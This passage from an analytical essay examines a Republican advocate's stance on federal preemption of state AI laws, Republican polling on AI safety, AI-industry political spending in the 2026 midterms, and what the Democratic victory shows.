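Other conservatives have made arguments that Stewart has not. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. In *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he counted child safety, consumer protection and fraud among the states' traditional powers. He also reversed the argument about California, saying that if American governments write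 no rules, global companies will follow the strict ones from Europe and China.

Despite the Tenth Amendment, a federal AI law would very likely prevail over state laws on the same subject, because Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and that plainly includes selling an AI model across the country. Haskins has a better case against the White House, which tried to stop a state law without a federal statute to replace it.

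The Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) accused the administration of breaking a promise. According to the article, Trump's order and Sacks had both assured conservatives that the White House would leave child safety laws alone, but its first major target was a bill from a reliably Republican state that included a child protection plan. The accusation is mostly fair, although the order's exemption covered only the legislation that the White House was to recommend to Congress, and HB286 dealt with much more than children. Still, if the White House objected only to the other parts, it could have said so, and it offered Fiefia no changes.

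Michael Toscano, who directs the institute's technology work, also questioned how seriously Sacks took national security. He told KUER (2026) that Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, and that those sales seemed to Toscano far more dangerous than Fiefia's bill. Stewart could easily use this argument, since his network campaigns for tighter chip controls, but he does not appear to have done so.

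Elected Republicans have been blunter than Stewart. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that "state-led efforts are fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fiefia told voters that standing up for states' rights matters most when a fellow Republican holds the White House. He has since won a state Senate seat, and in December he debated preemption in Washington with an industry representative and a privacy advocate, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

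### Can he hold both positions?

Someone can consistently want a federal law and object when Washington blocks a state one, as long as no federal law exists yet. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, holds much the same views. He has defended the states' right to make AI laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026), and has asked Congress for guardrails on advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. HB286 also allowed for a federal law by letting Utah's AI office adjust the reporting procedures if Washington adopted equivalent or stricter ones.

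Blackburn has gone further and proposed terms for a trade. When she helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, she said Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed protections of its own. Her bill, as she outlined it that December, would set one federal rulebook and override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. In exchange, AI developers would owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. Stewart's network has advertised in support of Blackburn, yet her bill would have overridden much of the public safety half of HB286.

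Stewart's positions would all make sense if his principle were "no preemption without a real federal standard". That principle rules out the moratorium and the December order, which gave the public nothing in return, and it allows something like Blackburn's bill. It also fits his record on children, where he supports a federal bill that would override Utah's own app store law, so he evidently doesn't object to preemption as such.

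But he does not appear to have stated this principle in public. An encyclopaedia entry on his organisation, *Public First Action*, lists opposition to preempting state AI laws among its positions, which sounds firmer than anything he has said himself. CNBC (2026) reported in July that the AI industry's political spending was meant to influence the bills then taking shape in Congress. Legislators could not tell from Stewart's statements which of those bills would satisfy him.

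The principle also does not settle the hardest question, which is how strong a federal standard must be before it should override state rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced state rules on frontier models and kept those on children, which fits Stewart's reasons fairly well. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. That fits better with Stewart's disappointment over Utah, but it would leave the patchwork of state rules in place.

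The Trump accord would be a harder case. If Congress wrote it into law with fines for companies that skipped the outside audits, it could be at least as demanding as HB286. If Congress kept the promises voluntary but overrode the states, companies would face fewer legal duties than they do now. Stewart prefers the word "guidance," so it is hard to tell whether he would object.

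## Do Republican voters agree with him, and did it show in the 2026 elections?

Stewart says most Republicans already agree with him. In June 2026 he told the Deseret News that regulating AI is "an 80/20 issue — and it's not particularly partisan". The newspaper traced the figure to unnamed surveys in which 80% of voters wanted government guardrails even if that meant slower development.

### Where the 80% comes from

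The closest match is a Gallup survey from spring 2025. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules, compared with 88% of Democrats. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to make slower development look popular.

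Stewart may also have had in mind a Fox News poll with an 80/20 split. Balara (2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were keener on speed than Democrats, but most Republicans still preferred caution.

The 80% figure is genuine, but Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and answers to its follow-up questions show how much support depends on the details. Only 54% of adults said the US government should create the rules for AI companies, about as many as wanted the companies to agree on shared rules among themselves. Stewart's stated purpose is to get federal guidance, so 54% is arguably a fairer measure of his support than 80%.

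Stewart has more support on pre-release testing. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. Vigers and Lall do not split these answers by party.

### What Republicans told pollsters in 2026

Three polls from 2026 report Republicans' answers separately. Fox News (2026) surveyed voters in May. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results that names no sponsor, reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. Later that month, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026) published the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

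| Poll | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public interest first | 77% | 83% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Put safety ahead of innovation | 73% | 80% |
| Labow, AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% |

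The parties are less than ten points apart on the first three questions, which is rare in American politics and supports Stewart's claim, but they are 22 points apart on the last. It is easy to prefer safety in general. Saying that AI is moving too fast is closer to a complaint about how things are going, and some Republicans may not want to make that complaint while Trump is president.

Many Republicans have no firm opinion of Trump's own AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure. Either Stewart or his opponents could still win over those who were unsure.

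*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that jobs and China divided Republicans. Most Republicans still chose caution when Fox mentioned China in its question, so Stewart may keep majority support despite the division, but his opponents can use it to argue against him.

The evidence on government action supports him more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, thought government had done too little to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) said its three surveys of voters in 2025 had found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption of state laws. The institute campaigns against preemption, so its figures call for more caution than Gallup's.

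Stewart also talks about hackers and foreign governments but not about losing control of AI, even though that argument is popular. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar support among Republicans and Democrats. If he avoids the subject because he thinks it would put Republicans off, this poll suggests he is wrong.

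Public First Action does not appear to have published any results from the polling of conservatives that it planned in July.

### What Defending Our Values spent

None of these polls asked whether people would change their vote over AI. A Republican can want safety testing, care much more about taxes or immigration, and vote for a candidate who opposes testing. Voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

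Republican primaries are a better place to look for an effect, because every candidate belongs to the same party. Stewart's super PAC spent much of its early money on them. By mid-June it had spent $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz, a House candidate in Texas, and had also supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In one week that month it spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for Celeste Maloy, Stewart's former aide, who faced former state lawmaker Phil Lyman in the primary for Utah's 3rd District. Stewart told the Deseret News that the group had interviewed Maloy about AI like any other candidate before endorsing her.

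In July, Public First Action launched its $15 million conservative project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Some of the money could not have affected the midterms directly. For example, the first round of advertisements praised Josh Hawley, who was not on the ballot because he had won re-election in 2024. The group also promised to support members who had kept preemption out of the annual defence bill, so the project partly rewarded past votes in Congress.

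Four days after the launch, Fox News Digital reported that Defending Our Values would back two House candidates, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. These were the July project's first campaign investments. *Two House races take center stage* (2026), News Radio KOTA's version of the article, calls them the super PAC's first, but the super PAC had already spent millions on other races.

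Both men faced crowded August primaries. Each expected a competitive race against a sitting Democrat if he won, Shomari Figures in Alabama and probably Jared Moskowitz in Florida. A person familiar with the group's plans told Fox that the group chose them as likely advocates for taking on Big Tech, protecting children online and outpacing China. Those goals do not include testing frontier models. The group also saw the two seats as important to keeping the Republican majority in the House, which the party then lost.

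Even if all these candidates won, their victories would be weak evidence of what Republican voters think of AI. Maloy was a sitting congresswoman, Ricketts was a sitting senator, and Marques had Trump's endorsement. Both AI networks helped Byron Donalds, the candidate for governor of Florida, so neither could treat his result as evidence of what voters thought of its policies. In July Axios judged that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone".

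The Republican contests also received only a small part of the AI money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Assemblyman Alex Bores in one Democratic primary in New York, about nine times what Stewart's committee had spent on De La Cruz and Maloy together. Public First's Democratic committee supported Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher.

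### Whose money is it?

Lyman made the funding an issue in Utah, presenting the advertisements as proof that Maloy was complicit in an attempt by Anthropic to shape the rules for its own industry. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he told the Deseret News. Maloy replied that her campaign was talking to voters about her conservative record and could not coordinate with outside groups, though Lyman had not accused it of illegal coordination.

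Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both sums were only for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to help or oppose candidates at any level of government. If the group has kept that condition, Anthropic's corporate money did not pay for the Maloy advertisements, and Lyman's charge is wrong as he put it.

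But the condition stayed private for about two months. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported in April that Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. Public First Action had not corrected the many news stories that assumed the money would pay for campaigns. Transformer pointed out that this assumption probably helped the group by making it look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was.

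The restriction on Anthropic's gifts also has less effect than it seems to. Tax rules forbid a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. So each restricted dollar that Public First Action spends on public education lets it spend more of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's gifts can also cover costs that those donors would otherwise have to pay.

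It is also hard to tell education from campaigning. Transformer describes an advertisement in which Public First Action tells viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asks them to call him about AI safeguards. The group doesn't tell anyone how to vote, so the advertisement may well count as education.

Stewart could make a better reply by pointing to the group's other donors. According to Axios, Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. Anthropic had therefore supplied at most a quarter of the total, and its July gift would have raised its share to no more than about 40%. But the nonprofit does not have to disclose its other donors, so a voter in Utah cannot check whether they have a stake in AI.

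Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic executives and employees gave much of the $3.4 million it raised in the second quarter. The super PAC passed nearly all of that $3.4 million to the network's Democratic committee rather than to Stewart's.

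Some of the policies Anthropic supports also count against the idea that it is buying itself light treatment. It wants developers to test dangerous models and submit them to independent evaluation. It also wants governments to be able to fine companies and to slow or block a release that carries a serious risk of catastrophe, which is more than Stewart has clearly asked for. But a large developer can bear such costs more easily than a small competitor. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which Stewart's network promotes and which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic could believe in these rules and still profit from them, so Lyman was entitled to ask whether it would profit.

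The same objection applies more strongly to the other side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticizes both networks and counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few rich individuals to groups active in the midterms. Leading the Future had $31 million at the end of June, after giving $20 million to its affiliates. The three committees tied to Public First Action had about $2.1 million between them, including $315,000 held by Defending Our Values, according to Axios. Public First Action could still send its committees some of the money it had raised, but Stewart's side clearly had less. Carson has long conceded this, and says his side needs less money because the public agrees with it.

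### What the Democratic victory shows

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Two days after the election, Spicer blamed Republicans for losing ground on AI safety and urged them to win the issue back by 2028. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, reached much the same conclusion in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), calling it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won".

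It is not obvious that Republican voters agree with Stewart, or that this affected the 2026 elections. Spicer and Trahan both have policies to promote, since Spicer wants Congress to write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law and Trahan has her own bill. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress, but she does not say how many Republicans gave that answer or whether it changed anyone's vote.

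Her strongest evidence comes from local votes in ten states, where people decided more than 40 measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one. With results that lopsided, many Republicans must have voted for limits, at least in the more conservative places. But people can object to a data centre's noise or its use of water and electricity without having a view on whether frontier models need testing. Stewart's super PAC is also neutral on data centres, the subject of the clearest votes Americans cast on AI in 2026. Maloy supported data centres in a debate while the PAC was advertising for her.

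There are also simpler explanations for the Republican defeat. Only 37% of likely voters approved of Trump's performance in the mid-September poll, and 61% disapproved. A president's party usually loses seats in a midterm even when he is more popular than that. AI may have been one of the party's stronger issues. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it, and called this the poll's only silver lining for the party. The AP-NORC poll two weeks later found the parties roughly level on the issue. Neither result suggests that AI was hurting Republicans six weeks before the election, though opinion could have changed in October.

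The AI super PACs did not test the question in November either. A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported that Democrats bought $4 million of advertisements using AI against Republican incumbents in swing districts. Comparing those districts with similar ones where the advertisements did not run would reveal more about AI's effect than the national result does.

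Stewart claims that conservatives themselves want these rules. Even if the issue of AI did help Democrats win, that would not prove him right, because the swing could have come from independents or from Democrats who might otherwise have stayed at home. It would still give Republican politicians a reason to listen to him, since a party that has just lost Congress has to win back voters outside its base. Stewart does not appear to have commented publicly on what the election showed.

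Doug Fiefia's victory may be the most useful result for Stewart. Fiefia publicly defended HB286 against his own party's president and still won a state Senate seat as a Republican. His win shows that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI safeguards and keep his political career, though one race in Utah cannot show that voters chose him because of AI.
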